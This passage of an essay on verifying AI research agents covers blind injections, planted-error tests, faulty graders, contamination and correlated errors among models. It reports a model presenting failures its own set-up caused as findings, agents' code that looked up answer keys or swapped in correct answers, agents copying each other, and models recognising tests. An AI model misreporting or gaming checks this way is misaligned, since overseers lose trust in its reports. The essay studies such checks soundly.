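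But a single success is very weak evidence of how often the search misses signals, because even a poor search will find some of them. LIGO also used many ordinary simulated signals, which are better for measuring the miss rate. To estimate false alarms, physicists shift one detector's record in time against another's, as Weber did. For the first real detection, in 2015, they repeated the shift until 16 days of data had yielded the equivalent of about 608,000 years of background noise (Elder 2023, *On the "Direct Detection" of Gravitational Waves*).

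The injection also stood in for a real signal, on the assumption that a gravitational wave moves the mirrors as theory predicts and has roughly the shape physicists expect. Elder argues that physicists can test a detector by intervening on it, but have no such control over a distant pair of black holes. They must interpret the waves using models of black-hole mergers, which, as Elder explains elsewhere, they can confirm only with those same waves. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, find that simulations let physicists extract more information from the data, but also build assumptions from general relativity into the result. A successful injection therefore shows that the search can find the kind of signal its designers expected. LIGO warned in its account that the first real detection might look nothing like the injected signal.

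### One sound chemistry report and five altered ones

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tested the free version of ChatGPT in a similar way, using a student laboratory report on making adipic acid from cyclohexene. One version of the report was sound, and five others each contained a deliberate fault. Lavinda gave ChatGPT each version in a new conversation and asked it to calculate the yield (the product obtained as a share of the most the reaction could produce) and evaluate the work. In a second message, Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant had looked at the results and thought something was wrong, without saying what. In a third, Lavinda asked for a line-by-line check.

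| Version of the report | First response | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accepted it | Kept the right yield but raised some doubts |
| Product mass more than doubled, giving a yield of 121 percent | Caught the fault | Still caught it |
| Melting point about 18 °C too low for a "pure" product | Caught the fault | Still caught it |
| Infrared signal matched to the wrong chemical bond | Caught the fault | Still caught it |
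| About a quarter of the hydrogen peroxide the reaction needs | Missed it | Caught it |
| 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres | Missed it | Caught it, but gave the wrong yield |

The model found three of the five faults at first and all five after the challenge. The line-by-line check found no more. The model first took the litres figure literally, built a consistent calculation around it, reported a yield of 51.2 percent and praised the product's purity. After the challenge, it identified the unit error but kept the 51.2 percent, although the correct yield was about 55.5 percent. Lavinda therefore gives separate scores for finding an error and repairing it.

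All six replies to the challenge began by granting that the teaching assistant might well be right, including the reply about the report with nothing wrong in it. When the model checked that report line by line, it called the melting point "almost too good". A user therefore learns very little from hearing an agent agree that something is wrong. It is more useful to see whether the agent can name a fault that the user can confirm.

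This was a small pilot, with one conversation per version, one chemistry experiment and one person judging the answers. Finding three faults out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from about 15 to 95 percent, and one sound report is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Some of the altered versions also changed more than one detail. But the design is easy to copy. The economist could take an analysis they know to be right, make a copy with one mistake, and see how the agent responds to each.

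### Planted errors in economics papers

The Zurich project that has agents write economics papers has run a much larger test. Its agents wrote 1,000 papers on policies between January and April 2026, too many for people to review by hand. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests whether language models could do the reviewing. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott drew up the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), planted such errors in papers, and measured what share of them each model found. By September they had tested 80 configurations.

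Early reasoning models, about eighteen months before, found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83 percent, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest price at which a model could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

If these rates carried over to the economist's 40 wrong reports, the early models would have found about 12, the best models in February about 33, and Codex 5.6 Sol nearly all. There are reasons to doubt that the rates would carry over. The 99 percent comes from papers with one planted error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models catch a smaller share when a paper contains several. They also measured false alarms with an earlier model, so their results don't show how many sound passages Codex 5.6 Sol would object to. And the benchmark covers only the kinds of error in the classification,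 which they expect to keep revising.

The models also gave confidence scores, but these were too poorly calibrated to show when a paper no longer needed human review. With reliable scores, the economist could save time by reading only the papers where the checker's confidence was low. Without them, a high detection rate reduces the number of errors that remain, but the economist still has to guess which papers contain them.

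### Benchmark scores and real work

Many users rely on published benchmarks, which are known-answer tests that somebody else runs. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into a single scale, but a combined score can hide differences that matter to a particular user. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that it had set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

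Epoch AI, a research organisation, also tests models on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and about as much context as a new employee would get. Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for its staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to replacing a person, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

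The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating so few tokens that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models, although its own set-up had caused them.

Hong (2026) tested newer models in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores on the index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Someone who knew only that these two led the index could not have told whether either was ready to take over Epoch's work.

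Work like this has no single right answer, so the tester needs another standard. Epoch uses a list of requirements. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, uses finished work by a paid professional, and human judges decide whether the agent's version is at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety, July 2026) reports that the best agent met that standard on 15.8 percent of projects. The economist could similarly compare the agent's work with past analyses that colleagues consider good, although paying expert judges would make each test expensive.

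### When the answer key is wrong

LIGO's scientists had concluded that two black holes merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. But according to the envelope they then opened, the injected signal represented a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours they traced the difference to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. Once they allowed for these bugs, the analysis recovered the right values.

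Tests for AI agents often have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of several benchmarks by submitting answers to them. In one benchmark, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one on 27 of 82 tasks. In another, the grader gave full marks to a solution missing a necessary piece on 36 of 106 programming tasks. In a third, which uses a language model as the judge, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when the same answer was resubmitted.

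When a test fails, testers tend to blame the agent before the test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. The testers had initially attributed all but one of these problems to the model. Most of the defects made the graders reject correct work, so a user who trusted the scores would have relied too little on the agents.

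The team found some of the defects by solving each case exactly as the instructions told the agent to. If the grader rejected that solution too, an agent following the instructions could not reach the pass mark. The team found another defect when three language models produced identical results that differed from the official answer. They checked the specification and found that the official answer was wrong. They had missed the error earlier because they checked the official answers with the same program that generated them.

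### Cases that are easier than the work

For most users the biggest difficulty is that the known cases may not represent the real ones. People tend to know the answers to questions that were easy to settle, and an agent will probably find many of those easy too. The best remedy is to pick some of the real outputs at random and pay for an independent check of each. If the economist had experts redo 30 of the 200 reports, the economist would expect about six to be wrong. Because chance decides which reports the experts see, the sample would not favor easy cases, and the check would also avoid selective feedback.

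If nobody can check the real outputs, the economist can choose known cases that resemble them in features that might matter, such as sample size, type of data and method, and score each group separately. The tests should also use the same set-up as the real work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, when the organisers ran it with their standard software. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 99.9 percent, as EconoTimes (2026) reports. A user whose set-up differs from both can't assume that either score applies to them.

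Planted errors may also differ from the errors that agents really make. A person who plants a mistake usually changes one thing and leaves the rest of the paper intact, whereas an agent that misunderstands its data may repeat the error in every table. Two surveys of automated checkers recommend testing them on the material they will have to judge. *No Free Checker* (2026) argues that if a checker will score a robot's own attempts, its error rate needs to be measured on such attempts, not on demonstrations by a human operator. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which covers 58 studies of checkers used in training language models, adds that a checker's errors change as the model improves, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy as training proceeds.

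Naturally occurring errors are one alternative. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake, and tested whether models could find it in the original version. These are real mistakes that the authors initially missed. However, the collection leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, which may be the hardest to find.

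### Answers the agent may have seen

An agent can also pass a known-answer test by remembering the answer. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test or a discussion of it, a problem called contamination. This is a particular problem for the economist because a policy question with a well-established answer is likely to appear in many papers, textbooks and lecture notes. The agent might reproduce the published estimate even if its analysis was poor, and an agent with web access could look it up.

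One response is to use answers that are too new for the model to have learned. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to match the gains from a recent machine-learning technique, starting without the paper that introduced it, which the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the improvement the human researchers had obtained.

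Another method is to compare an old test with a new one of the same kind. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game nearly ten years old that their training data covers extensively, and then its sequel, which came out in 2026. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of games in the original and 35 percent in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that the model plays the new game better. But if its success had come only from training data about the original, it should have done badly on the sequel.

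The economist could also write a program that generates records for thousands of imaginary workers, with a minimum wage that lowers employment by exactly 2 percent, and ask the agent to estimate the effect. Nobody has published the answer, and the economist can produce as many versions as they like, including some in which the policy has no effect. But invented data are tidier than real data unless the economist adds the missing values, odd codes and confusing labels that make real surveys difficult. A good result shows that the agent can handle the problems the economist thought to include.

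### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, in which a model may have a reason to appear well behaved. The effect on accuracy in research tasks is less clear, but an agent that took more care over apparent tests would score better on known cases than on ordinary work.

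The wording of a request can reveal that it is a test. Asking an agent to find the mistake in a report implies that there is one, so Lavinda began with a routine request to evaluate the work. Removing such cues makes a test harder to detect, but a capable model may still detect it from an unusually neat problem or round numbers.

LIGO solved this by making tests and real events look the same to the people analysing them. The economist can do likewise by mixing 20 known cases in with the 200 real ones, using the same style of file name, formatting and instructions, and keeping a private list of the known ones. If the agent can't tell them apart, it has no basis for treating them differently. The economist can check this by asking a separate copy of the agent to pick out the known cases. If it does no better than chance, they are probably hidden well enough.

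A drawback of this method is that people who know some cases are fake may doubt the real ones. When LIGO picked up its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the scientist whose recollections appear in LIGO's *New Territory* immediately assumed that someone had injected it. A month later, Evans was still presenting slides on whether the signal could be fake. The economist's private list also has to be accurate, since they will need it to remove the planted cases before anyone uses the results.

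## Agreement between separate instruments, runs and agents

When the economist has no known cases that resemble the real work, they can give the same question to a second agent and see whether it reports the same result. A match is good evidence only if the two agents were unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Two kinds of microscope

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a well-known argument for trusting agreement in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, inside blood platelets. To find out whether the dots were real or produced by the microscope, researchers put platelets on a tiny grid with lettered squares, took electron micrographs, and then looked at the same squares under a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement.

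An electron microscope forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope uses light that the specimen gives off. Hacking argued that two such different processes would hardly ever produce the same false pattern. The researchers could rely on this argument without already knowing what platelets contain, as long as they knew that the two microscopes work differently. The argument covers only faults in the microscopes. If something had damaged the platelets before imaging, the damage could have appeared in both images.

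### Regnault's thermometers

Agreement between instruments of the same type can also be useful. Hasok Chang gives an example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early nineteenth-century physicists did not know which fluid expands evenly as it gets hotter. To find out, they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be right.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Regnault avoided this circularity with a test he called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because those made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers did much better, and changing the density of the air inside them made little difference to their readings, so Regnault chose air.

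Comparing thermometers of the same type can show that the type is unreliable, since mercury thermometers that disagree can't all be right. But it can't show that a type is accurate, because air thermometers all depend on how air expands and could agree while all being wrong by the same amount.

### The mesosome

For years, microbiologists agreed that bacteria contained "mesosomes", folded pockets of membrane that probably were not there. From the 1950s, many laboratories saw them in many species under electron microscopes, and researchers suggested that they helped cells divide, copy their DNA or respire. But the laboratories had usually treated the bacteria with chemical fixatives first. When microscopists began freezing cells rapidly instead, they saw few mesosomes or none. By the mid-1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that the preparation created them.

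Philosophers disagree about what this case shows. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that agreement between methods did not settle the question, because mesosomes appeared under several preparations and microbiologists had to decide which to trust. Sylvia Culp replied that the results as a whole favoured the view that mesosomes were artefacts, once weighted by how independent the methods were. Robert Hudson thinks microbiologists judged how reliable each preparation was and did not count agreeing methods. On any of these views, one more laboratory using the same fixative added very little evidence.

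### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two agents answer questions that each have two possible answers, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment, and each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of questions.

Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, and the second is wrong on 60 percent of the questions the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent of questions. The second agent's other errors, 8 percent of all questions, are on questions the first gets right, so both are right on 80 − 8 = 72 percent.

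| | Independent errors | 60 percent overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| They agree (sum of the two) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.04 / 0.68 = 5.9% | 0.12 / 0.84 = 14.3% |

If two agents each have error rate e and the second is wrong on a share q of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on is wrong with probability eq / (1 − 2e(1 − q)). When q is 1, this probability is e, so an agreed answer is no more reliable than one agent's answer alone.

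Two independent agents would agree on 136 of the economist's 200 reports, and 8 of those would be wrong. The agents with overlapping errors would agree on 168, and 24 of those would be wrong. The economist might well find the greater agreement in the second case more reassuring, although it is weaker evidence.

The economist can use disagreements to choose which reports to check. If the agents' errors were independent, they would disagree on 64 reports, including 32 of the first agent's 40 mistakes. With overlapping errors, they would disagree on only 32 reports, and checking all of them would uncover only 16 of those mistakes.

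Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two mistaken agents can then disagree. With four equally tempting options and independent errors, an answer both agents gave would be wrong only 2 percent of the time. A shared misunderstanding would remove much of this advantage by leading both agents to the same wrong answer.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

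Statisticians can use latent class methods to estimate how often sources are wrong, using only the pattern of agreement among them. The "latent class" is the true answer, which is hidden.

A simple version uses three agents and a two-way question. If errors are independent, and each agent is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is true, then agents 1 and 2 agree with probability

a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂,

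which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three agents form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees 68 percent of the time, then (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1 = 0.36, so 1 − 2e is 0.6 and each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time. An error rate of 80 percent would fit equally well, so the method also requires that the agents do better than chance.

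Medical tests are more complicated, because a test may miss sick people at one rate and flag healthy people at another. Two tests therefore have four error rates, and the share of people who are sick is a fifth unknown. Cross-tabulating the results in one population gives only three independent numbers. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that the unknowns can be estimated by adding a second population with a different disease rate, which gives three more numbers and only one more unknown, for six of each. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations.

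A year earlier, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a method that handles several raters and more than two categories, as when doctors grade patients. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view. It then estimates each rater's error rates against that guess, gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and uses the weighted ratings to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

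In their standard form, these methods all assume conditional independence: for a given true answer, one source's mistake does not change the chance that another will make one. If the three agents have the 60 percent overlap from the table, each pair agrees 84 percent of the time, and the equations give an error rate of 8.8 percent when the real rate is 20 percent. The economist would expect about 18 wrong reports, not 40, because the method counts agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Statisticians can add terms for dependence, but they then need more data or outside knowledge to estimate the extra unknowns.

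### Running the same agent again

Rerunning an agent takes little effort and works like Regnault's test. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) shows that two agents given the same task and data can reach different conclusions. One source of variation was how the code broke ties when sorting, which changed which records counted as first occurrences. If reruns disagree about whether a policy raised employment, and the question has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

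Reruns that agree may be repeating a mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models' ability to follow paths in images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that random errors would rarely match.

Coding agents repeat mistakes too. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four models several times on 50 tasks. GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 on 33. An agent's wrong fixes resembled one another far more on these tasks than on tasks it failed only some of the time. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models were consistently wrong, so switching models would often not have helped there.

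Consistent answers tend to be correct, mainly because agents are both consistent and correct on easy tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that agents were right more often on tasks where they took similar steps each time. On the hardest questions, however, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were scored as wrong. A high failure rate was built in, because the study defined hard questions as those that models mostly failed. About 30 percent of the failures that an annotator checked also differed from the correct answer only in wording. Even so, the economist shouldn't assume that a stable answer to a hard question is correct.

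### Different models, same mistakes

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. But pairs of models from the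 same company shared more errors than other pairs, as did pairs of more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the rest. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

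Later studies have found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user without the answers could not have known which one to believe.

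Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of models that judge which of two responses is better. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always fail together. The 60 percent overlap in the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The paper's main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Its average correlation was 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

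Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those figures, an answer that two of them agree on would still be wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors were independent.

Using a different company's model made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. It was only 0.07 between leading and small models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote scored 91.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the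 mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and the three strong models scored 68.0 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences are related. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected if they were independent. Combining their votes with Dawid and Skene's method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

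Kohli's "correct" answers are the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed. Where the majority view is debatable, nine models may all be marked wrong only because they interpreted the sentence differently. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of their reference answers barely affected the correlation. But errors caused by ambiguity are not random, so some of the overlap Kohli measured may come from the answer key.

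### Many agents on one dataset

Research analyses allow more choices than multiple-choice questions, so agents have more ways to disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and specified which quantity each analysis had to estimate. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams had tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The agents also reached conflicting conclusions on all three datasets, even among the 67 percent of analyses that an AI auditor judged valid.

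The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between prompts that described the hypothesis as implausible and prompts that told the agent to search hard for support. Just calling the hypothesis plausible had a much smaller effect. If an economist pushes every agent towards the same conclusion, some of the agents' agreement will come from the prompt.

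Agents can also agree because they were trained on the same published result. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents recalled earlier findings from their training data instead of analysing the data they had been given. In their 150-agent study of trading data, Gao and Xiao put each agent in a separate container because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's outputs.

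All 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line, even though they worked in isolation. In the human study that Gao and Xiao were imitating, 58 percent of teams used an approach based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trend lines by asking for an average change per year. Running another hundred agents with the same models and instructions would probably have produced more trend lines without testing whether a trend line was the right choice.

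Agreement among agents running on one company's models can also make a result look more certain than the evidence allows. Of the 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, 34 measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 running on Anthropic's models. The middle half of the OpenAI agents' estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Anthropic agents. But the one OpenAI agent that measured volume in dollars estimated growth of 5.8 percent a year, close to the 6.1 percent typical of Anthropic agents that did the same. The OpenAI agents mostly agreed because they had made the same choice, one that other analysts could reasonably reject.

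### Agents reviewing one another

Gao and Xiao next had agents review one another's reports. After reading the reviews, 42 percent of agents changed how they measured something, but their estimates did not move closer together. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and many copied them. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If agents agree after reading one another's work, the economist can't count their answers as separate evidence.

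Reviews can still uncover mistakes. In the research swarms run by Gusev and Bernal Neira, a fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and agents from one company checked some of the work done by agents from the other. At one point the agents reported certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 optimization problems. A later agent found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 bounds passed a recheck. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. The audit showed that the justifications for the rejected bounds did not hold, but it did not show that any of the original bounds was false.

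Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, and did so before a person had looked at the work. This shows that agents can catch serious mistakes, but not how many they miss. No person independently reviewed the same material, and a mistake that every agent overlooked would not appear in the record.

A larger experiment tested when such reviews can be trusted. *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks in 35 human-run laboratories and produced 936 studies. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the paper to 19 November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, the agents reviewed one another in a journal that one of the laboratories founded.

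Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If broken and corrected drafts were equally common, an objection would raise the chance that a draft was broken from 50 to only 52 percent. The corrected versions disclosed the weakness, and the journal's agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

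Reading the code was more useful. When the referees were unavailable, the editor inspected the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' labels were somewhat informative, but the guest editor had to run the scripts to find out which criticisms mattered.

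King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But better reviews are not necessarily more independent. Yue Shen's team used a separate reviewer agent in a protein-design competition. According to Torres's summary of Shen's account, the reviewer helped but could still miss errors because it shared assumptions with the agents whose work it checked.

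### Choosing a second source

The first precaution is to keep the second agent from inheriting the first one's interpretation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that if an agent misunderstands a specification, its program can pass its tests even though both are wrong. A second agent that reads the first one's code, reasoning or tests may adopt the same misunderstanding. The economist should give the second agent only the question, the original data and the documentation. If the question is ambiguous, both agents may still misread it in the same way.

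A model from another company is worth trying, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it will often make the same errors as the first. Different data can provide a stronger check. If the first analysis used a household survey, the second could use payroll records, which don't contain the survey's coding errors. Rapid freezing similarly helped microbiologists by removing a step used to make all the earlier images. A different statistical method can also reveal that a result depends on one assumption. When such analyses disagree, the economist has to work out whether one is wrong or they measure slightly different things.

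The economist can estimate the overlap between two agents by running both on tests with known answers and counting how often the second fails where the first does. If the first agent is wrong 20 percent of the time, measuring a 60 percent overlap to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 of its errors, which would require roughly 460 tests.

A check that runs code depends less on the reviewer's opinion, because the reviewer can compare the code's output with the reported result. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used agents to check whether the code behind 36 papers reproduced 133 tables and figures. The papers' authors first stated what their code should reproduce and where it might fall short, so the agents did not have to guess. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues. Further checks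 supported closing all of them, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

Rerunning the code does not show whether someone has interpreted the result correctly. In the 936-agent experiment, audits recomputed headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68 percent presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. If the economist's agent did the same with a minimum-wage study, a rerun would return the same estimate with the same wide margin of error, and the conclusion would still be wrong.

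## Judging a result by how it was produced

An economist who can't check an agent's estimate can still look at how the agent produced it. Similarly, scientists often trust an instrument's reading because they know how the instrument turns what it measures into a number.

### Understanding the instrument

A Geiger counter contains a tube of gas with a strong electric field across it. Radiation passing through the gas knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the resulting charge as a click. A physicist who understands this can trust the clicks without confirming each one, and knows to distrust them when the voltage is too low.

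Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists need different grounds for trusting physical instruments and for trusting procedures such as computer simulations. A physical instrument uses a causal process that works the same way whether or not anyone can explain it. Galileo could keep improving his telescopes even though seventeenth-century astronomers had no adequate theory of refraction. A simulation works only if its mathematics suits the problem, so its users need to know which principles it applies and when they hold.

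Deep learning, the method behind language models, fits neither description. No physical process connects a network's output to the world the way heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. A network does follow a procedure, but nobody wrote its rules. Training adjusted a vast set of numbers until the outputs matched the examples, and researchers can read all of them without learning what principles they encode. Duede thinks a good record does not make up for this, because networks that score equally well on test data can behave differently in use.

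Duede also rejects the comparison with human experts. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because the mathematician has a proof that other people can evaluate. The mathematician's reputation is a reason to think that a good proof exists. Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can examine them. Tools that show which parts of an input influenced an output only estimate how the network would respond to a slightly different input. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but on new grounds, which might come from experiments on the networks.

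This argument applies best to a network whose prediction is all the user gets. An agent can also write a regression in ordinary code, which an economist can read to judge whether the method suits the data. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists could test the structure without understanding the dream. In knot theory, neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, and mathematicians then proved theorems. The proofs did not depend on the network, so its opacity did no harm.

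Most research still relies partly on the network. The economist can read the line of code that drops 300 records, but the decision to drop them may rest on the agent's judgement alone.

### Rare but serious errors

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) argues that users can be justified in believing an output without seeing inside the algorithm. On this view, called computational reliabilism, the output only has to come from a reliable process, meaning one that is accurate most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, from the scientific concepts and methods built into the algorithm, and from debate among the people who use its results.

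The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that an algorithm can be right nearly every time and still make an error so serious that nobody should still call it reliable. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke apart about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had worked properly on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 it tried to store a velocity reading that was too large for the space allotted.

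A calculation shows why frequency alone is not enough. If a right report brings the economist a benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, accepting reports without checking is worthwhile on average only if the error rate is below b / (b + c). If a right report saves one day of work and a wrong one leads to a policy mistake that wastes 999 days, the error rate must be below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, the economist would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be confident of that.

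Durán accepts that the objection is serious and answers it with four conditions for deciding whether to keep relying on an algorithm after such an error.

| Source of the error | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A one-off miscalculation | Run it again, and suspect a systematic fault if the same error returns |
| Changed conditions | A face-recognition system meets people wearing masks | Suspend reliance until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system |
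| The wrong evidence of reliability | A network that classified faces as criminal or not scored about 95 percent, with no theory of crime behind it | Give up that evidence when better evidence undermines it |
| Missing evidence | NarxCare, a system that scores patients' drug use, flagged a patient whose pets' prescriptions were in the patient's name | Have experts debate the output and cross-check it |

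These responses are mostly used after somebody discovers an error. The Ariane engineers saw their rocket break apart, but no visible failure will expose the economist's 40 wrong reports. Rerunning an analysis won't help either if the agent repeats its mistakes, because the economist can't tell which repeated answers are wrong. It is more useful to stop relying on the agent temporarily when conditions change, since the economist can prepare for this in advance by recording which kinds of data the agent has handled well.

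Durán concedes that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, and reserves it for critical cases. The economist could likewise recheck the few reports that would do the most damage if wrong.

### Someone who can answer for it

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects that reliability leaves out responsibility. Scientists have to trust the colleagues they depend on, because they often lack the expertise to check their work. Many philosophers distinguish this trust from mere reliance. A colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted them, whereas users of a broken instrument are only disappointed.

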